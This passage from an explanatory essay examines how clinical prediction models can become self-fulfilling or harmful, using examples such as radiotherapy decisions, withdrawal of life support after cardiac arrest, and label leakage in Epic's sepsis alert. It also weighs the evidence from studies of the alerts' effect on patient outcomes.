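The centre could have cut treatment by the same amount with much less harm. If 65% of patients with slow-growing tumours would survive six months untreated, withholding radiotherapy from them instead would cause 25 extra deaths rather than 150. But the AUC would drop to about 0.58, so a centre that chose between the two rules by AUC would choose the one that causes more deaths.

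### When a model is self-fulfilling and when it is harmful

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold that separates the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if either group has worse outcomes than before.

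If the model predicts a good outcome, such as survival, and the treatment helps both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling, whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. The model is harmful if it leads doctors to stop treating a group that the treatment helped, or to start treating a group that it hurts. Neither result depends on how accurately the model predicted outcomes in past records, so a high AUC, even on records from other hospitals, can't rule out harm.

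A model can be self-fulfilling and beneficial. If the centre had previously treated no one, giving radiotherapy to the patients with slow-growing tumours would have helped them and widened the gap between the groups. To tell whether a change in AUC is good or bad news, one has to know what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
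|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The results in the table follow because only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens, which means that either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other has got worse. At the radiotherapy centre, treatment changed only for patients with fast-growing tumours, the group with the worse outlook, so a higher AUC must mean that more of them died.

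In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme and did not differ greatly between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The last row of the table includes a common and fortunate case. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 10% risk of a heart attack and half have a 30% risk, and nobody takes a preventive drug. The clinic adopts a model, gives the drug to the high-risk half and cuts their risk to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 20% of all patients to 12.5%, and the model's AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56. If the drug cut their risk to 10%, the AUC would be 0.5 and the model would look worthless. A clinic that monitored only predictive performance, the main focus of American and European regulators' guidance, might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

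### Calibration before and after

Calibration would have given the radiotherapy centre a better warning than the AUC. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated after doctors start to act on it, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to the outcome. Calibration on the old records means that the prediction for each group equals its old survival rate, and calibration afterwards means that it also equals the new rate. The two rates are therefore equal, so no change in treatment affected survival. In this setting, perfect calibration after deployment shows that the model was useless for choosing treatment, although a hospital would normally find it reassuring.

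The argument is weaker with more than one feature. Patients with the same prediction may then differ in other ways, so a change could help some and harm others without changing their average outcome.

Lost calibration shows that something has changed, but updating the model, as many experts recommend when performance drifts, could hide the harm. If the centre refits its model to the new records, the model will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, with an AUC of 0.75. It will stay calibrated as long as the centre keeps withholding treatment. New staff would see an accurate model and a group of patients who usually do badly, with no recent treated patients for comparison.

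These theorems apply narrowly, because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. If doctors already treated some patients in each group, the new rule can change treatment in both groups, and the AUC then no longer shows who gained or lost. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases, and models with many or continuous features, to later work. They offer their table for reviewing models that were deployed without a proper test, and do not recommend it for evaluating new ones. For new models, they want a trial that randomises which caregivers get the model.

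### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

The best real evidence on such forecasts comes from people who remain in a coma after doctors restart their stopped heart. Doctors use reflexes, brain waves, scans and blood tests to estimate the brain damage. If the outlook seems very poor, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues describe a 62-year-old they call Hans, who dies after such a decision. They consider the decision highly reasonable, but point out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

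The University of Florida's *Hibernation as a path to recovery* (2023) estimates that over 80% of deaths in this group follow the withdrawal of life support. More than 2,000 Americans a year die after doctors withdraw life support within the first 72 hours because they judge the neurological prognosis to be poor, and nobody knows which of these patients could have recovered.

Most of these forecasts come from doctors, but a model trained on the resulting records can learn to repeat them. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, identify four ways this problem can arise or get worse. A model can absorb doctors' mistaken beliefs if its builders don't account for treatment decisions, many of which are not recorded. Doctors and the model can then reinforce each other's mistakes. A wrong prediction by the model can also start a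 new self-fulfilling prophecy. And a decision to stop treatment that was right ten years ago can become self-fulfilling once better treatments exist, because the old deaths are still in the data.

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, measured how much the first of these matters. They used data on 1,254 comatose patients at two American medical centres, 29% of whom woke up. One of their models predicted whether a patient would wake, and counted everyone who died after life support was withdrawn as a patient who would not have woken. Another predicted the time to waking and treated the outcome as unknown from the moment of withdrawal, a method called censoring. The first model's predictions were systematically more pessimistic for the patients most likely to have support withdrawn.

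This shows that the choice matters, but not which model is right. Censoring assumes that patients whose support was withdrawn had the same prospects as patients with similar records whose support continued. If doctors withdrew support because of bad signs that the records don't contain, the censored model will overestimate patients' chances. The time-to-waking model had an AUC of 0.93 on patients from the centre where Elmer and colleagues built it and 0.83 on patients from the other centre. But no AUC can show which model is right, because nobody observed what would have happened to the patients whose support was withdrawn if it had continued.

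### What the records can and cannot reveal

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to fill this gap with expert opinion. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre, 620 (26%) regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 became brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died, some after doctors withdrew support and the rest from organ failure or another arrest, though doctors may have held back some treatments from this last group too. The recovery rate with full support would be 26% if all 1,431 would have died anyway, and 86% if all of them would have recovered. From the records alone, the rate could be anywhere between the two.

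In groups of three or four, 38 specialists spent more than 1,000 hours reviewing the 1,431 cases. Each separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if support had continued. The median estimate was below 1%, though in 64% of cases at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. At least one put it at 10% or more in 14% of cases, but all the specialists reviewing a case did so in only 18 cases. The specialists mostly thought the prognosis had been right, but they disagreed often enough to make it unsafe to record every one of these deaths as inevitable.

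The specialists' estimates have some support. When Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, and hid the outcome, the specialists typically judged recovery more likely than not. But nobody can check the estimates for the patients who died. The specialists also knew that these patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common. Those who worked at the centre itself gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere.

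The timing of withdrawals is a more concrete reason for worry. Half of those for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who woke took longer than 91 hours to do so.

Countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support provide a better test. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, used a Korean registry in which only 12 of 1,373 patients had life support withdrawn. They tested a European guideline that predicts a poor outcome when a patient who is still unconscious after three days has at least two bad signs from a fixed list. Of the 660 patients still unconscious at that point, 108 had recovered well six months later, and the guideline had predicted a poor outcome for none of them. The 95% confidence interval for this false-alarm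 rate extends to 3.4%. The guideline correctly predicted 58% of the poor outcomes. Single signs were less reliable. For example, brain scans taken in the first three days showed severe damage in 9 of 99 patients who later did well.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Absent pupil and corneal reflexes in the first week would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 5 of the 29 recovered patients who had that test (17%), and brain-wave patterns would have done so for 2 of 19 (10.5%). By day 14, no patient with two or more bad signs went on to have a good outcome. But each pair of tests was assessed in only 19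 to 33 recovered patients, so the confidence intervals still allow for false-alarm rates of 11 to 18%.

Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did badly despite continued care. A model fitted to the 101 patients whose care continued gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues infer that premature withdrawal was probably not the main explanation for the study's results. The inference is reasonable, but it is weakened because doctors had seen the tests, and bad results may have prompted them to withdraw support. It also relies on extrapolating beyond the model's data, since one brain response was missing in 48% of the excluded patients who had the test but in only three of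 the patients whose care continued.

The Korean and German results make it unlikely that forecasts made from several tests after the first few days are accurate mainly because doctors act on them. The results don't lessen that concern for early decisions based on one sign. Even in Korea, a doctor who expects a patient to die may try less hard, and most of the tests were missing for many patients.

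A computer model could make the problem harder to correct, because it might learn from deaths that its own forecasts had caused. King and Mertens, in a philosophical study of such predictions, trace these feedback loops to a lack of accountability, which leaves mistakes uncorrected. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and using data from patients whom doctors kept treating despite a poor forecast. This would help, but such patients are unlikely to be typical, since their doctors and families may have seen a reason for hope that nobody wrote down.

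### Predicting what happens under a stated treatment

To improve treatment decisions, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend estimating treatment effects or making predictions under intervention. The radiotherapy centre would then predict each patient's survival both with and without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the predictions would be 50% with radiotherapy and 20% without, so no one would take the low survival of untreated patients as a reason to withhold treatment.

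Sometimes the predicted outcome under one treatment option is enough to make a decision. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a patient whose risk would be low without treatment may not need it, however well it works, and that a very poor outlook even with treatment may be a reason not to treat. After cardiac arrest, the useful figure is the chance of waking if support continues, which the censored model was meant to estimate.

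Ordinary models don't provide these figures, and van Geloven and colleagues describe three common ways of handling past treatment, all of which fail. Some developers include the treatment as an input, as in the New Zealand equations that made blood-pressure tablets look harmful. Others keep only the patients who received the treatment, or only those who didn't, but doctors had reasons for treating some patients and not others. A third group ignores treatment altogether. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins, predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. Someone may have a low score because similar people later took statins, but the doctor wants to know the risk without them.

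An invented example shows how to correct for confounding. Suppose that half the people with a given set of characteristics x have an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. Of those with the diagnosis, 80% take a drug, and their risk is 14% on it and 20% off it. Of those without the diagnosis, 10% take the drug, and their risks are 7% and 10%. A plain comparison gives a risk of 13.2% for people on the drug and 11.8% for people off it, so the drug looks harmful, although it cuts everybody's risk by 30%. The correct calculation works out the risk separately for people with and without the diagnosis, W, and then averages in the proportions found among everyone with characteristics x:

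E[Y(d) | X = x] = Σ P(W = w | X = x) × E[Y | D = d, X = x, W = w],

where the sum runs over the values of W. This gives 10.5% with the drug and 15% without it. The doctor who uses the finished model doesn't need to know W, but its developers do.

The calculation is correct only if W covers all the confounding and there is overlap for every combination of x and w. Eligibility, the choice of treatment and the follow-up must also all begin when the doctor has to decide. The radiotherapy centre's own records lack overlap because it used to treat everyone, so they don't show the 20% survival rate without treatment. The centre would need a trial, or records from hospitals that had treated only some of these patients.

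### Statins and blood-pressure drugs

For some treatments, researchers can combine the effect found in earlier trials with a model fitted to ordinary records. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using the records of four million people in Britain. It illustrates the method with a hypothetical 65-year-old, Jane, who has type 2 diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140 and raised cholesterol.

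An ordinary model put Jane's risk at 17.7% with blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% without them, the same reversal as in New Zealand. Sperrin and colleagues then fixed the drugs' effect at the value found in trials and estimated the rest of the model from the records. The new model put her risk at 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without them.

Suppose Jane takes the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model now gives her a risk of 11.1%, even though the drugs have only worked as expected. It has counted their benefit twice, once because she takes them and again because her blood pressure is lower. Sperrin and colleagues solve this problem by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment. Her risk is then 13.0% with the drugs and 17.5% without, at both visits.

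The final model can handle several treatments at once, including changes in diet. An ordinary predictor estimates Jane's risk at her first visit as 16.9%. A second part adjusts this for changes in blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, using effects derived from published trials and reviews. For example, each additional unit of blood pressure multiplies the rate of disease by 1.025, so a fall of 20 units divides it by 1.025²⁰, or about 1.64, and lowers her risk to 10.7%. Statins would instead reduce her risk to 12.6%, and bringing all three measurements to healthy levels would reduce it to 6.2%. The model assumes that a given fall in blood pressure has the same benefit however Jane achieves it.

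The final model was well calibrated, but most of the checks assumed that the treatment effects were correct. Sperrin and colleagues also ran a check without that assumption, keeping only people who stayed on a given treatment plan and reweighting them to represent everyone. In this check, the model appeared miscalibrated. However, a few people had very large weights, a sign of poor overlap, and the same method gave reversed estimates of the drugs' effects. It probably did not remove all the confounding in the records. The check therefore neither confirms the model nor gives a strong reason to reject it, and confidence in Jane's figures depends mainly on the trials behind them. Many trials have tested statins and blood-pressure drugs, but doctors can't expect similar evidence on withdrawing life support, because hardly anyone would agree to randomise it.

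### Whether ordinary forecasts are futile

In 2025, researchers in psychiatry disagreed about how useful a prediction model is if it ignores causes. Krishnadas and colleagues had argued that such a model "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call this overstated and misleading.

They agree that a psychiatrist can't use a predicted risk alone to choose between treatment A, treatment B and no treatment, and needs causal methods for that. But a forecast can identify people who are likely to do badly under current care and who might benefit from extra help that works on average. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the one-year risk that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence. For a patient at high risk, a clinic might treat drug misuse, arrange more frequent visits or help with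 unstable housing. They add that causal models depend on untestable assumptions and are hard to validate.

Simple arithmetic supports them in some cases. If an intervention cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, a 30% risk falls by six percentage points and a 5% risk falls by one, so the people at highest risk benefit most. The argument fails if the people at highest risk respond least. Extra visits that would help a patient who forgets their medication may do nothing for a patient with the same risk score whose risk comes mainly from drug misuse.

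Van Amsterdam and colleagues' results suggest that whether a forecast does harm depends largely on how the clinic uses it. Using it to give high-risk patients extra help, without taking anything away from others, does harm only if the help itself harms those patients. At the radiotherapy centre and in the early withdrawals of life support, however, a forecast of poor survival leads doctors to do less. Krishnadas and colleagues' warning is justified for decisions like those, but too broad for a clinic that uses a score to offer more care. The distinction is less clear in a clinic with a fixed number of staff, where extra visits for one patient mean fewer for another, whose risk may be low partly because of the visits they already get.

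## Sepsis alerts: a predictor that read the doctors' suspicions

A clinic that uses forecasts to offer extra care is unlikely to make a poor prognosis come true. But it may gain nothing, because the forecasts may only repeat what its doctors already think. American hospitals had this problem with an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals.

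Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. That version is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting. Epic trained it on data from three healthcare organisations and kept it proprietary. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The alert doesn't recommend a drug or a dose, unlike the treatment rules that researchers have learned for septic shock.

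Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call Epic's sepsis prediction model perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. According to Epic's figures for August 2025, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

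For an alert to save a life, the score has to cross the threshold before staff suspect sepsis, staff have to respond by giving antibiotics or fluids sooner than they otherwise would, and the earlier treatment has to help. The AUC bears only on the first of these conditions. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality, but this may partly reflect differences in how quickly sicker patients are treated. False alarms can also do harm by leading to unnecessary antibiotics and taking staff away from other patients. If a doctor has already started treatment, even an accurate alert can change little.

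### Predictions made after the doctors had acted

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap in AUC came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

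The model's inputs were another problem. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics, or a blood culture to test for bacteria, usually already suspects an infection. A score that rises after such orders can predict sepsis well without giving the doctor any new information. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is supposed to predict.

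An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order early blood cultures for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that scores patients with a culture order as 1 and the rest as 0 has an AUC of 0.85, above the range Epic reported. Before the doctors place any orders, the model scores every patient as 0, so its AUC is 0.5.

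Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered for version 1, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They calculated the AUC from each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-offs. The first was discharge, and the second was the time when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third was either that time or the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis, whichever came first. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

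| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | AUC of a model without orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Of the patients flagged before any sign of treatment, 5% went on to have sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. Doctors therefore learned nothing from an alert at that stage. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which using the model did not get patients antibiotics sooner, a result one would expect from these figures.

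Leakage doesn't explain the whole decline. The last column shows a simple model that Kamran and colleagues built from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, without orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, its AUC fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the drop therefore probably came from having to predict earlier with less information. The scoring method may also have contributed, because a patient whose record is cut off early has had fewer chances to reach a high score. This could help to explain an AUC below 0.5.

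### What version 2 changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues say it addressed earlier concerns about the method, including the use of antibiotics as inputs and the non-clinical definition of sepsis. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. But Dutta and colleagues list medication and procedures among its inputs, so some of what staff do can still influence the score.

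Wong and colleagues tested the model at four American health systems, using 227,091 visits and stays, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The AUC for scores before the sepsis criteria were met ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors recognised the sepsis, depending on the health system. Version 1 did worse on the same patients at all four systems.

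This is strong evidence that the new version no longer depends mainly on doctors' suspicions. The new version still raises many false alarms. At thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so there were roughly three to seven false alerts for each correct one. The threshold needed to catch 60% also varied from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

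The definition of sepsis still depended partly on doctors' suspicions, because a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed would therefore count as not having it, although an alert should help that patient most. Staff could also see the alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, it could help create the diagnosis that made it look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. They also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available.

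Dutta and colleagues ran the model with its scores hidden from staff, so that alerts couldn't influence them, during 198,494 visits and stays in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89, and it didn't fall when they used only scores from before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. A measure of precision also rose in that comparison, which suggests that the group had more sepsis, so the drop may not be due to leakage.

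The more worrying figure is the AUC of 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. In this study, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Including them raises the AUC, but doctors seldom need help distinguishing minor complaints from sepsis.

The AUC also depends on whether researchers evaluate each patient once or every prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently at three hospitals near Boston, without retraining it on local records. They first evaluated each patient once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When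 they instead checked each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

A nurse who receives an alert is in the second situation. The low figure from Boston is probably partly due to the lack of local training and to how the researchers averaged across hours, since Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over an eight-hour window with a locally trained model, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. None of the three studies measured whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

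### Comparing answered with unanswered alerts

Some of the most striking claims that sepsis alerts help patients come from studies in which every patient had an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. The study analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, it found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert was confirmed by a doctor or other provider within three hours than among the rest.

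Staff may find it easier to confirm alerts for some patients than for others. Suppose that 1,000 flagged patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 1,000 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Staff promptly confirm 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the confusing ones. If confirmation has no effect on mortality, 160 of the 1,200 confirmed patients (13.3%) die, compared with 140 of the other 800 (17.5%). Prompt confirmation would still appear to lower mortality by over four percentage points.

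Adjustment removes this error only if the records show which cases were confusing. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Even perfect adjustment would estimate the effect of answering an alert quickly, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know the effect of having alerts at all.

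*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) has the same weakness. Among 2,906 ward patients with alerts, it compared those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. Unless the analysis prevents it, patients whose hearts stop before anyone responds are counted in the second group, which makes responding look more effective than it is.

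### Before and after an alert arrives

Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces an alert comes closer to answering the buyer's question. COMPOSER, an opaque neural network, sent sepsis warnings to nurses in two American emergency departments. Taj and colleagues report that the in-hospital death rate among 6,217 patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model of earlier trends predicted (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Antibiotics came sooner only when nurses responded that they would notify a doctor immediately. This is consistent with the alert working by prompting staff to act, but the study had no comparison hospital over the same period, so another change in care could have contributed to the lower death rate.

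The only study Dutta and colleagues found that suggested Epic's model improved outcomes was also a before-and-after comparison. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on version 1 was introduced. The researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and an alert can lead staff to record milder cases. If a hospital has 100 severe cases and 20 deaths, its death rate is 20%. If staff start to record 50 mild cases as well, with one death among them, the rate falls to 14% although no lives were saved.

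A larger study examined the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary score for patients at risk of sudden decline from any cause. At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, the software automatically called a rapid-response team of critical-care staff to the bedside when a patient reached the highest-risk category. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

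When the team is called automatically, no busy nurse has to decide whether to pass on the warning. Many alerts fail at that step, so a real benefit is plausible. However, the hospitals also trained staff and raised awareness of patients' decline, and the researchers credit the programme as a whole. The comparison can't show how much the score contributed, or whether a simpler score with the same team would have done as well.

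Two other designs deal better with changes over time. Taj and colleagues describe a system in which nurses reviewed the scores remotely before contacting a rapid-response team. Nineteen hospitals introduced it on different dates. Deaths within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold were 16% lower, after adjustment, at hospitals with the system than at hospitals still waiting for it. The hospitals did not adopt it in random order, so the early adopters may have been better organised.

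The other design compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are much like them but don't trigger an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study the Epic Deterioration Index at one hospital, where an alert led nurses and doctors to meet about the patient. The alert was associated with a 10.4-point reduction in the risk of an escalation, meaning a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This comparison is better protected against confounding than the TREWS one, but it applies only to patients near the threshold. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because Gallo and colleagues counted fewer rapid-response calls as a benefit, whereas the New Jersey programme was meant to save lives partly through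 more of them.

### What the randomised trials found

In the best of the sepsis trials that Taj and colleagues review, researchers at an American emergency department randomised 598 patients with sepsis to usual care or to an alert from a proprietary model. The alert flagged the patient's record and automatically messaged a pharmacist. It cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those given usual care. Taj and colleagues judge the trial to be at low risk of bias, but it took place at only one hospital, and the pharmacist's involvement may have mattered as much as the prediction.

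A trial in Thailand assigned whole shifts at an emergency department to either an opaque machine-learning alert or a conventional rule-based alert. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour under the machine-learning alert and 60.1% under the conventional one. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the machine-learning alert, at 46 minutes instead of 50. Because both groups had alerts, the trial measures what the better predictor added, a more demanding test than comparing it with no alert.

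The smallest trial had the most dramatic result. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 142 intensive-care patients, in which a machine-learning system telephoned the charge nurse. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower than with the existing rule-based detector. With about 70 patients in each group, that is a difference of roughly nine deaths, which is too few to be confident in such a large effect.

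Alerts seem to speed up treatment in some hospitals, but the evidence that they reduce deaths is much weaker. Kosmidis and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of machine learning in nursing and midwifery, five of them on sepsis or acute deterioration, and found that several of the controlled comparisons showed no effect or were too imprecise to interpret. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from older warning scores combined with rapid-response teams.

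If each hour's delay raises the risk of death by 4%, the 42 minutes saved in the American trial would reduce deaths by about 3%, and the four minutes saved in Thailand by about 0.3%. The 17% relative reduction reported for COMPOSER would require doctors to treat patients nearly five hours earlier. Either the alert helped in ways other than speed, or the 4% figure is too low for the patients the alert reached, or something else lowered the death rate.

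If 10% of patients with sepsis die, a 3% relative reduction lowers the rate to 9.7%. A trial would need about 155,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Trials with a few hundred patients can show that an alert speeds up treatment, but they can't rule out a small effect on survival in either direction. Larger trials are under way. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a protocol from October 2026, describes a multicentre trial of a cardiac-arrest alert with a stepped-wedge design, in which groups switch to the alert at different times in random order.

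### What openness would have revealed

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to read, but it was opaque because Epic kept it secret. If Epic had published the inputs, any doctor could have noticed antibiotics on the list and asked whether the score would rise only after treatment began. Hospitals could also have seen that the model predicted billing codes if Epic had published its definition of sepsis. Epic could have disclosed both without building a new kind of model. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Medical Xpress reported that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, called for more open-source models that outsiders can easily validate and that hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

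Reading the weights would have raised the suspicion but not settled it. How much a model relies on doctors' orders in practice depends on when the doctors place them, and the weights don't contain that information. Kamran and colleagues needed only the times of the scores and the orders, so they could have run the same test on a model whose workings nobody knew. Their simple model used no orders, and its AUC before treatment was still only 0.51, so removing orders from the inputs would not have been enough.

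Version 2 is more complex than version 1 but performs much better before doctors act, so complexity was not the main cause of the earlier failure. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic gives customers full details of the model's development. Those details can help a hospital find errors, but it still has to test the timing on its own patients. It can do this safely by running the model silently before showing anyone the scores. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because their hospitals already depended on the alerts for care, which is a good reason to do the test before switching an alert on.

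A timing test can't show how staff will respond to the warning. Staff may ignore an alert that arrives four hours before the doctor suspects sepsis if the previous six were false. To find out whether the alerts help, a hospital could calculate every score but show alerts for only a randomly chosen half of its patients or shifts. Comparing outcomes between the two groups would measure the effect of the alerts as staff actually use them. With enough patients, researchers could also estimate who benefits most. These may not be the patients with the highest scores, since doctors are likely to notice the most obvious cases without help.

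## Choosing which students to help: dropout warnings and financial-aid reminders

School counsellors can't attend to everyone, so schools have to decide which students to help first. Many American schools use an early warning system to predict who will drop out and start with the students at highest risk, an approach called risk-based targeting. By 2015, over half of the country's public schools had such a system, according to a federal survey cited in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023).

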